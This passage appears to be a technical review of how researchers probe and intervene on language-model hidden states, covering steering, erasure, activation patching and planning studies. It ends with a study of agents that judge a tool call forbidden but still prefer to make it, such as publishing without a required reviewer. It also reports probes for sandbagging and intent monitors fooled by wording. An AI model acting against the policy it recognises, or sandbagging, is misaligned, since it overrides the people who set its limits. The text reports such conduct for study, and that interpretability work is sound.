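If a probe relies on particular words, its performance should drop when those words are deleted. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent in several language models had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the experimenters removed the most predictive words. The paper interprets the probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

A score that far below 0.5 means the probe still detected a signal but ranked the examples in reverse. If it had relied only on the deleted words, its score would have fallen to about 0.5.

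Suppose a probe adds 5 points for a threatening word and subtracts 1 for formal phrasing, and malicious prompts contain both while harmless prompts contain neither. Malicious prompts score 4 and harmless ones 0, a perfect ranking. Deleting the threatening words reverses the ranking, because every malicious prompt then scores −1 while harmless ones still score 0. Sinha found a milder reversal on Mistral without deleting anything. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others had an AUROC of 0.282 when tested on separating attacked-but-safe runs from clean ones.

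Deleting words may also delete the intent. "Steal the password" without "steal" isn't malicious, so even a probe that detected intent perfectly should change its score. The same doubt applies to *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, which filters out text that reveals a behaviour, such as the system prompt or the chain of thought. This filtering lowered probe AUROC by 8 to 38 points across tests of sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some of the filtered text may also have caused the behaviour, as a system prompt with instructions to sandbag does.

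Minimal pairs avoid this by keeping the vocabulary and changing the meaning. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on the minimal pairs in *The Illusion of Intent*. In a pilot study, training on paired examples made probes substantially more robust. Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and found false positive rates of 40% to 80%.

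A minimal pair is two versions of a task that have different correct answers but share certain inputs exactly. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves that a decoder given only the shared inputs can't exceed 50% accuracy on such pairs, because it must give the same answer to both versions and so is right at most once per pair. If the two prompts contain the same words equally often, this limit applies to any classifier that only counts words. But the prompts must differ somewhere, perhaps in word order, and the proof doesn't cover a decoder that uses that difference.

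Choosing the right shared inputs takes care. Sion tested whether a model's state before a choice contains information about where an unchosen option would have led. A preregistered probe got both members right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's choice. Exploratory work then showed that a decoder that had identified the chosen target could find the unchosen one by elimination. In a redesigned test, Sion varied which of two unchosen options continued and checked that the vectors representing those options were identical in both versions. Probe accuracy was 52.1% (p = 0.18), although the positive controls worked. Sion doesn't take this as proof that the model represents no alternatives.

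The chance of getting both members of a pair right depends on how a decoder guesses. A decoder that guesses independently on each member gets both right 25% of the time, but one that always gives the two members opposite answers, and otherwise guesses, gets both right 50% of the time. Sion noticed this in simulations and switched to accuracy on individual cases, for which chance is 50% either way.

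### Probes that survive misleading wording

Some probes detect more than vocabulary. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict three properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, as a booking does. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right. Much of the data came in families of eight requests that shared a setting, with one request for each combination of the three properties. Each family stayed on one side of the train-test split.

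On 920 ordinary test requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 92.5% to 94.8%, and the text baselines scored 83.3% to 86.0%. A more informative test used 220 requests with misleading wording. One stated how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, then asked for that number. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but no lookup is needed. On these requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3%, and the baselines scored 35.9% to 38.6%. The probes beat more than word counts, since one baseline used sentence embeddings from a separate language model.

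The probes still lost over 30 points when the wording was misleading. The effect of wording also differed across the three parts. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 97% on requests that tested whether something would change in the world, but 67% on those that tested the need for calculation.

This is evidence that the probes detect meaning, but not that they detect anything private to a model. All four models had the same labels, which describe the request, so in effect each model is a control for the others. Their scores were within about four points of one another, and none had a clear advantage. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

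Jiao and Anderson controlled the wording more tightly. They took 180 pairs of agent transcripts from TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling hazards. Within each pair, every message and the final action are identical to the byte, and the transcripts differ only in the schema, or technical description, of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, the safe version names the tool's two inputs "username" and "password" and describes them. The unsafe version names them "u" and "p" with no description, so nothing shows which input should receive the password.

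At each layer, the researchers computed the average difference between the last-token states of the unsafe and safe versions in each pair, then checked whether this direction ranked the unsafe version higher in pairs left out of the average. At Qwen3-4B's best layer, it did so in 98.1% of pairs. To test whether the direction only detected a damaged schema, they made the same kind of edit to a tool that the agent never called. The direction ranked this version above the safe one in 54.4% of pairs, which is within chance for 180 pairs. It ranked the edit to the called tool above the edit to the unused tool in 95.6% of pairs.

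The control rules out any readout that only detects that some schema in the prompt is incomplete. To rank these pairs, the readout has to depend on which tool the agent called, but this need not involve a judgment about safety. While processing the call, the model probably attends to the called tool's description, which would carry that description's wording to the last token, but not the unused tool's. A direction for "the relevant description is sparse" could produce all three results.

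The labels don't record behaviour either, because Jiao and Anderson did not rerun the agent after the edit. "Unsafe" means that TraceSafe specifies a hazard, not that the agent acted differently or the call failed.

### A worked case: answering or asking first

*From Behavior to Mechanism*, published in August 2026 by Ali Jalal-Kamali, combines a behavioural label, a shuffled-label test, a cross-model reader and an intervention. The study gave models 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values they were trained on, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and answered most of the other 58. Five other language models labelled the responses by majority vote.

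Jalal-Kamali read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, at every fourth layer. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, peaking at 0.866. To compare these scores with chance, Jalal-Kamali repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer. Accuracy beat chance at every layer tested from 4 onward, and from layer 16 onward the real score exceeded all 200 shuffled ones.

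The score at layer 0 looks odd because a probe on the last token's embedding should score exactly 0.5 if every prompt ends with the same token. The most likely explanation is that "layer 0" means the output of the first transformer layer, where the prompt's wording could already raise the score. Chance could also explain the score, since layer 0 is the only layer not reported to have beaten its shuffled scores.

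For the cross-model control, Jalal-Kamali trained an identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. The probe scored 0.72, so 22 of the 70B model's 37 points above chance are available from a small model reading the same requests. Jalal-Kamali attributes this to ambiguity, because requests that lead to clarifying questions tend to be less clear.

The remaining 14 or 15 points are probably not noise, since each score has a standard error of about 4 points. But the 1B model is weak at processing text, and Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the larger model may just represent the same prompt in more detail. A better control would have been a model from another developer that is about as large as the larger model and, ideally, asks clarifying questions about different requests than it does.

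Jalal-Kamali then intervened. The direction was the average layer-40 state for requests that led to a question minus the average for the others, computed on half the requests. Adding it to the hidden states while the model answered the other half changed how often the model asked a question:

| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

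The strongest push is about as large as a typical hidden state at that layer (median length 12.1). The steering runs had no random direction for comparison, but the removal experiment did. Jalal-Kamali removed each hidden state's component along the direction at all 80 layers, and the number of questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50. With the two halves of the data swapped, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 questions, respectively, even though it changed the text of most responses.

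So the model does use information along this direction when it decides whether to ask, but that doesn't make the information independent of the prompt. The direction may well represent how ambiguous the request is, which the 1B model can also partly detect. A model that asks questions about ambiguous requests would have to use that information, and a probe on any model that understands the prompt well would then predict the first model's behaviour fairly well.

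## Intervening on hidden states to test whether information is used

Showing that a model uses a decodable property requires changing its hidden states and measuring the response, as Jalal-Kamali did in steering and removal experiments. The main methods are adding a vector (steering), removing a property (erasure), and copying in a state from another run (activation patching). All three can produce false positives and false negatives.

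### Steering

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. The direction is usually the probe's weights, or the average state of cases with the property minus the average state of cases without it. The experimenter adds αv at a chosen layer and position, lets the remaining layers run normally, and records the action. The test needs several strengths in both directions, and random vectors of the same length for comparison.

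If we ignore the rescaling step, adding αv to the final layer's hidden state changes the log odds of token A over token B by α(u_A − u_B)·v, where u_A and u_B are the tokens' unembedding vectors. For earlier layers, the experimenter has to run the model to find the effect.

A positive result means v changes the action more than random vectors do, so later layers respond to that direction. It doesn't show that the model relies on v in normal operation, because α may be far larger than the natural variation along v. A null result means only that later layers didn't respond enough to a change of that size and direction at that location.

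### Erasure

For a probe direction w of length 1, the simplest erasure is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Since w·w = 1, w·h′ is always 0, and the probe gives every case the same output. A newly trained probe may still predict the property, because the property can affect many dimensions. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) therefore trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on the edited states, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label.

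Mean projection needs no probe. With two classes, it computes the difference between the class means, δ, and projects out that direction, which leaves both classes with the same mean. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower log loss, or any other convex loss, than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, the classifier gives the same output at both, so its average loss is at least that of always guessing that output.

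LEACE, the method this paper introduces, equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the states. It subtracts the overall mean μ, rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, and finds the component that correlates with the label. It then reverses the rescaling and subtracts that component from the original state. For two classes, this works out to

h′ = h − [a·(h − μ) / (a·δ)] δ, where a = Σ⁻¹δ

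and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. Each state moves along δ by an amount that depends on its reading along a. Setting a = δ instead gives mean projection, apart from a constant shift. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering to delete a concept is also a special case of LEACE, for states that already have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation.

Making the class means equal doesn't remove all information about the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC. For example, suppose class A always scores 0, and class B scores −1 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest. Both means are 0, but a random A case outscores a random B case 75% of the time. A nonlinear classifier that checks whether the score is exactly 0 makes no errors, and a model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could use this information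 too.

If erasing a property harms performance more than removing the same number of random directions does, that is evidence that the model uses the property. If performance is unchanged, either the model doesn't use the property at that point or some usable trace of it survived.

### Activation patching

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from a real run. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs the model on a base prompt and substitutes the saved state at the same place. If the output moves toward the source prompt's answer, the saved state contained something that differs between the prompts and that later layers use.

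To patch only the direction v, of length 1, the experimenter replaces the base state h_b with

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

where h_s is the source state. This changes the reading along v to the source prompt's value and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

A null result from patching the whole hidden state at one position is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the information than a null result from patching one direction, because the whole state includes information a linear probe can't read. However, other positions may still carry the same information. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the state at either word at layer 2 moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

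### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can accurately decode from its hidden states. They used INLP to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states, then passed the edited states to the layer that predicts words. Without any edit, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

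| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
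| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but erasing this information from the hidden states didn't make word prediction worse. Probe accuracy was also uncorrelated with the effect of erasure across the six properties, though six is too few to support a firm conclusion.

The phrase result is limited to edits to the final states, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The input also included the word BERT was predicting, which makes the task easy. When they masked the word, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they erased phrase starts and to 56.2% after they erased phrase ends. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively, so boundaries may matter slightly when BERT has to predict a masked word.

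The result for grammatical relations has the opposite problem. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins word prediction.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the six tests. INLP needed 240 to 779 projections, while the newer methods needed 12 to 45. The table compares word-prediction accuracy (%) after erasure with accuracy after the same number of random projections.

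| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random projections lowered accuracy more than the targeted ones in two of three cases, so the targeted drops in those cases weren't evidence that the model used the information. With the newer methods, targeted erasure always lowered accuracy more than random projections did. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer, accuracy recovered to about 97% for mean projection and LEACE. For grammatical relations after INLP, it recovered to only 87%, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too.

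The rerun therefore strengthens the case that BERT uses grammar to predict words, but makes the effect look much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP and 7 to 15 points with the newer methods. Mean projection and LEACE both equalise the class means, but their estimates differ by a factor of two, so the size of the drop depends on the method as well as the model.

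Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries because the data weren't available, so the best-known example of a decodable but unused property still depends on INLP. INLP removed few directions in that case, so the concern is that it may not have fully erased the property, rather than that it removed other information as well.

### Why a null can mislead

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, ran amnesic probing on a task where they knew what result to expect. Their models judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one noun. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply "No animals bark". The right answer depends on only two features: how the two nouns are related, and whether the context allows replacing a noun with a more general one or a more specific one.

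In a RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both changed it by 0.3 points. Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer itself. The accuracy of new probes for the answer dropped from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy dropped only 1.6 points. The same erasure lowered a second RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points and didn't lower a third's. It didn't lower the accuracy of two BERT models either, but probes could barely recover the answer from their states even before the erasure.

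The first model's classifier still extracted the correct answer from the edited states, in a form that the linear probes had missed. The usual logic of amnesic probing would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the model doesn't use this information to produce its output. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the states are highly redundant and that INLP removed too few dimensions. They also treat the classifier as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear layer, which could recover information that no linear probe detects.

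The reverse test, *mnestic probing*, keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. Adding back directions for the answer, or for the two features combined, raised accuracy sharply, and much faster than adding random directions did. Directions for the noun relation did almost as well, but those for the context weren't clearly better than random ones. The random results varied widely, and as few as three random directions sometimes matched the full model, so the test needs more than one random baseline.

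The two tests can disagree because erasure tests whether the model needs a copy of the information, while the reverse test checks whether that copy is sufficient. Suppose a hidden state holds two copies of a signal, x₁ and x₂, both +1 or both −1, and the model acts when x₁ + x₂ is positive. Erasing x₁ changes no actions, because x₂ still determines the sign of the sum. Keeping only x₁ also changes no actions, so x₁ is sufficient even though the model doesn't need it.

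In real models, the second copy may be at another token position, or in a component that becomes active only when the first one fails. *LEACE* partly addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn so that later layers can't easily restore it.

A probe's direction can also differ from the one the model uses. Suppose the hidden state is (a + n, n), where a is the property and n is unrelated noise. The best probe uses w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and recovers a exactly. If later layers use the sum of the two numbers, a + 2n, then the model uses the property, because the sum depends on a. But neither steering along w nor projecting it out changes the sum, so both tests find no effect. Steering along (1, 0), the direction of the difference between class means, would change the sum.

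The edit may also be too weak to change the action. If the log odds in favour of calling a tool are 6, the model calls it with probability 99.8%. An edit that halves the log odds lowers this only to 95%, and under greedy decoding the action does not change. Recording log odds as well as actions would reveal the effect. A null result counts as evidence against use only when a similar edit is known to work and the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

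### Why a positive can mislead

Editing a hidden state can change behaviour by damaging the state, as INLP did when it removed most of BERT's dimensions. It can also change behaviour by removing or adding a property that correlates with the target property. Editing random directions controls for general damage but not for correlated properties.

Some edits produce states that the model never produces on its own. If w·h normally lies between 9 and 11, simple projection sets it to 0, and the later layers' response to 0 is weak evidence of how they respond to the difference between 9 and 11. Steering with a large α has the same problem. LEACE avoids this particular problem by leaving the average unchanged.

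Patching a single direction can give a false positive even though its values come from real runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1. Along the *disconnected* direction c, the two prompts differ by Δ, but no later layer reads it. Along the *dormant* direction d, later layers would respond, but the prompts don't differ. Now patch along

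v = (c + d)/√2

The readings along v differ by Δ/√2, so the patch adds (Δ/√2)v = (Δ/2)(c + d) to the state. This moves the state by Δ/2 along the dormant direction and changes the output, although neither prompt would have moved the state that way. The experimenter sees that v separates the prompts and controls the answer, and concludes that the model uses it.

Makelov and colleagues found a case where they concluded that patching wrongly suggested a language model uses a direction in its hidden states. The model must predict which of two names comes next. The most effective direction they found in an MLP layer seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this error.

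Comparing the one-direction patch with a whole-state patch reveals the problem in the toy case. Replacing the whole state leaves the dormant direction unchanged, so the output doesn't change. Patching along the perpendicular direction, (c − d)/√2, would move d by −Δ/2, cancelling the effect of the one-direction patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must together move the output in the opposite direction.

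Patching a direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole state when researchers train the direction to have a large effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such a direction on the final state before the output, and patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the excess largely disappeared across fourteen models. The larger effect therefore comes mostly from the training objective and doesn't show that a direction isolates the property better.

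### Completeness and selectivity

An experimenter can check the edit before interpreting the model's response. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) train separate *validation probes* on data not used to design the edit, then run them on the edited states.

*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target property. If the edit was meant to replace one value with another, then

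completeness = 1 − distance(probe's output, certainty in the new value)

If it was meant to remove a property with k possible values, then

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance(probe's output, equal probability for every value)

The distance is total variation, which for two values is the difference in the probability of one of them. *Selectivity* is 1 minus the distance between the probe's outputs for some other property before and after the edit, divided by the largest possible distance. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares probes on real and random labels. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores 0 even though its selectivity is 1.

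Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). These are the final-layer scores of four of the methods, each at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
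|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, replaces the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, replaces the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With two values, INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave the more likely value a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each state across their boundaries instead of removing the directions they use. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods were the most reliable.

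AlterRep also gives the clearest evidence that a model uses the information. In most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy on verb forms from 98.6% to nearly zero. If the intervention had only damaged the hidden states, BERT would have been guessing, with accuracy around 50%. Instead, BERT consistently chose the verb form for the opposite number, as expected if it uses the subject's number.

The scores for removal are harder to interpret. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun is either singular or plural, so no natural sentence produces the state that removal aims for. The validation probes were trained on natural states, and their confident outputs on these unnatural ones may be errors. If so, part of INLP's low completeness comes from the probes. Replacing a value avoids this problem and lets us predict a specific change in behaviour, so it is the better test where it is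 possible.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Games provide good examples of future actions that are both decodable and used. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It treats the 64 squares like tokens, and they ran it without the engine's search, so it had to choose a move in one pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't.

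A probe predicted the third move of the solution, Leela's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialised network.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" makes a small change to each board that alters Leela's choice of move but barely affects a weaker network. It then copies the hidden state of one square from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

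The patch replaced everything stored at that square, so its effect may not come from the information the probe reads. A narrower intervention targets one attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing only the attention weight between those two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the evidence to the fifth and seventh moves, though probe accuracy falls for more distant moves.

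A model can use information without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different move. Probes still decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Zeroing the same attention weight still lowered the winning move's log odds, by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Because Leela's output was already a different move, an experimenter who recorded only its chosen moves would have concluded that it did not use the look-ahead.

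Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves over sacrifices. They steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Steering with random vectors had much less effect. This shows that the preference for safety influences the choice of move, but not that steering merely stopped late layers from overriding a correct move found earlier. In a general set of puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it may favour attacking moves more broadly.

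### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The labels came from the agent's later actions. Both probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

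Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the hidden state of a square at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level by the long route.

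After interventions at the third layer, the agent took the longer walking route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The random-vector rate for walking is unreliable because its standard deviation was 38 points across five attempts, so the box result is more convincing. An agent that was merely damaged by the intervention would be unlikely to complete a level by a specified detour, so the result is hard to explain unless the agent uses these representations as a plan.

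Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, on a network that plans short tours through a set of points. They strengthened the signals for later stops on an alternative route without changing the two candidates for the next stop. They reported evidence that the later stops affect the choice of the next one.

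### Steering where a decoder fails

Steering can also work when a decoder fails to recover the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector is the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples minus the average after prompts without them. Nadaf added the vectors to the models' hidden states on prompts without examples, across six models and twelve tasks.

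The decoder was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output vectors to the hidden states of earlier layers. It counted as successful if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases at the best layer. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of answers were right. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked and the logit lens failed. The reverse happened in 3. A small neural-network probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10, so the information was present in those 5 in a form the logit lens couldn't decode.

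The other five cases are less paradoxical than they look because Nadaf applied the decoders to states from the unsteered model, which had seen no examples and may not have started on the task. The steering vector supplies the missing instruction, and later layers can then work out the answer. This explanation fits the finding that steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Successful steering in these cases shows that the model can respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that the model was already using information stored there.

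## An experiment on safety judgments and tool choices

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, published in September 2026, Chen and colleagues study agents that correctly judge a tool call to be forbidden but still prefer to make it. They use probes, steering and state swaps on the same scenarios to test whether the information behind the judgment affects the choice of tool. They conclude that safety information remains available when the model chooses, but that the variables controlling its stated judgment have little control over its action.

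### One scenario, two questions

Chen and colleagues wrote scenarios in twelve families, covering topics such as code review, consent to data use and approval for access. For example, a policy might require a second reviewer before a software package goes public, though the publishing tool would run without one. The model receives each scenario in two prompts, one for a safety judgment (ALLOW or BLOCK) and one for the final action, a tool call.

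Each of the 240 scenarios in the main set has four versions, which vary whether the policy permits the call and whether the call is executable. The task, the tool, its arguments and the alternatives stay the same. The main tests use calls that are forbidden but executable, because a model might avoid a non-executable call even if the policy has no effect on its choice.

The models were Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Sixty scenarios from three held-out families included a tool call that was forbidden but executable. Qwen judged correctly but preferred the forbidden call in 16 of these scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60. Gemma's failure in every scenario is a little suspicious. Perhaps it ignores the policy when acting, but the scoring method could also favour the forbidden call, which would complete the task.

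The 60 scenarios come from three families, with 20 variants in each. Chen and colleagues compute their confidence intervals as if the scenarios were independent, so the intervals below are probably too narrow.

### Reading the policy at the moment of action

Chen and colleagues used a separate set of 120 scenarios for the readout. They trained a linear probe to distinguish permitted from prohibited calls using hidden states from the judgment prompts, then applied it unchanged to hidden states from the action prompts. With nine families for training and three for testing, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756 in the three models.

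The probe's ranking carried over better than its cut-off. In a separate diagnostic with the same families on both sides of the split, AUROCs at representative layers were between 0.997 and 1.000, but balanced accuracy was only 50% to 52% because the probe put nearly all action states on the same side of its boundary. Chen and colleagues then used 12 scenarios to adjust the cut-off without changing the weights, and balanced accuracy rose to between 92% and 100%. AUROCs were much lower on new families, which suggests that some of the signal is specific to a family.

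The labels come from how the examples were constructed, and both prompts include the policy. The probe can therefore decode, just before the model acts, whether the policy allows the call, but this doesn't show that the model has reached a judgment and carried it into the action prompt.

### Two directions and one margin

To measure the effect of an edit, Chen and colleagues score complete tool calls that they supply themselves. A call's score is its average log probability per token. The *action margin* is

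m_A = score(forbidden call) − score(alternative call)

A positive margin means that the model gives the forbidden call the higher score. The *safe-oriented effect* of an edit is −Δm_A, the amount by which the edit lowers this margin. For judgments, the margin is log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK), and the safe-oriented effect is again how much the edit lowers it.

The edits add a vector to the hidden state at the last prompt token. Chen and colleagues compute the *judgment direction* from the gradient of the judgment margin, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state moves that margin fastest. They average this gradient over training scenarios and point it toward BLOCK. They compute the *action direction* in the same way from gradients of the action margin, separately for each tool, and point it away from the forbidden call. Both directions use only the training families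 and have the same length when added.

| Model and layer | Judgment direction: effect on judgment | Judgment direction: effect on action | Action direction: effect on action | Ratio of the action effects, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 of 64 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.095 | 2.1% |
| Gemma, 32 of 62 | 42.7 | −0.0017 | 0.046 | 3.6% |
| Mistral, 24 of 40 | 6.5 | 0.0007 | 0.064 | 1.0% |

At matched strength, the judgment direction has 1.0% to 3.6% of the action direction's effect on action. The highest figure is Gemma's, but its effect went the wrong way, since pushing Gemma toward BLOCK very slightly increased its preference for the forbidden call. The ratio stayed below 11% at every strength tested.

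The action numbers look tiny because they are averages per token. If both calls were 30 tokens long, an effect of 0.095 would change the log odds between them by 2.85, or the odds by a factor of 17. The judgment direction's 0.0020 would change the odds by about 6%. For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare 6.5 on a one-word judgment with 0.0007 on a tool call, so the comparison has to stay within the action column.

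Reversing the judgment direction in Mistral reversed the effect on judgment in all 60 cases at every layer tested, but it reversed the effect on action in only 17% to 67% of cases, depending on the layer. If the direction consistently made the model more or less cautious, the effect on action would have reversed more often. The effects on action were only about a thousandth, and some of that may be rounding error, since the models ran in 16-bit precision where the hardware supported it.

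### How much the ratio can show

The action direction was bound to have the larger effect on the action, because it was chosen for that purpose. A small edit changes a margin by approximately the dot product of the edit with the margin's gradient, so among small edits of a given length, one along the gradient has the largest effect. *UNBIND* (2026) uses the same approximation to choose directions for making code models forget.

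The approximation also predicts the effect of an edit along a direction unrelated to the action. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d. Qwen and Mistral have 5,120 dimensions, so a random edit should have about 1.4% of the greatest possible effect. The share would be somewhat higher relative to the effect of Chen and colleagues' action direction, because that direction is an average from other scenarios and not the exact gradient for each case. A ratio of 1.0% to 3.6% is therefore about what an unrelated direction would produce.

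That might seem to settle the matter in favour of Chen and colleagues. If the model used its judgment to act, surely the judgment direction should beat a random one? It needn't beat it by much. Suppose both answers depend on a variable s, which records whether the call is permitted:

judgment margin = 10b + s

action margin = 5t + s

Here b affects only the choice between the words ALLOW and BLOCK, and t affects only the wording of the tool call. A push of length 1 along the judgment gradient goes almost entirely into b. It moves the judgment by about 10 but moves s, and therefore the action margin, by only 0.10. A push of length 1 along the action gradient moves the action margin by 5.1. The judgment push therefore has 2% of the action push's effect on the action margin, which is in the middle of the range that Chen and colleagues report. A typical random push of the same length in 5,120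 dimensions would move the action margin by 0.07, not far below 0.10. Yet this model uses s. If s differs by 4 between permitted and forbidden calls, changing it from one value to the other moves the action margin by 4.

So the ratio shows that the most efficient way to change the word ALLOW or BLOCK is not an efficient way to change the tool call. It does not settle whether the model uses the information about permission, because that depends on a direction along which these edits may barely have changed the hidden state.

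### The probe's own direction

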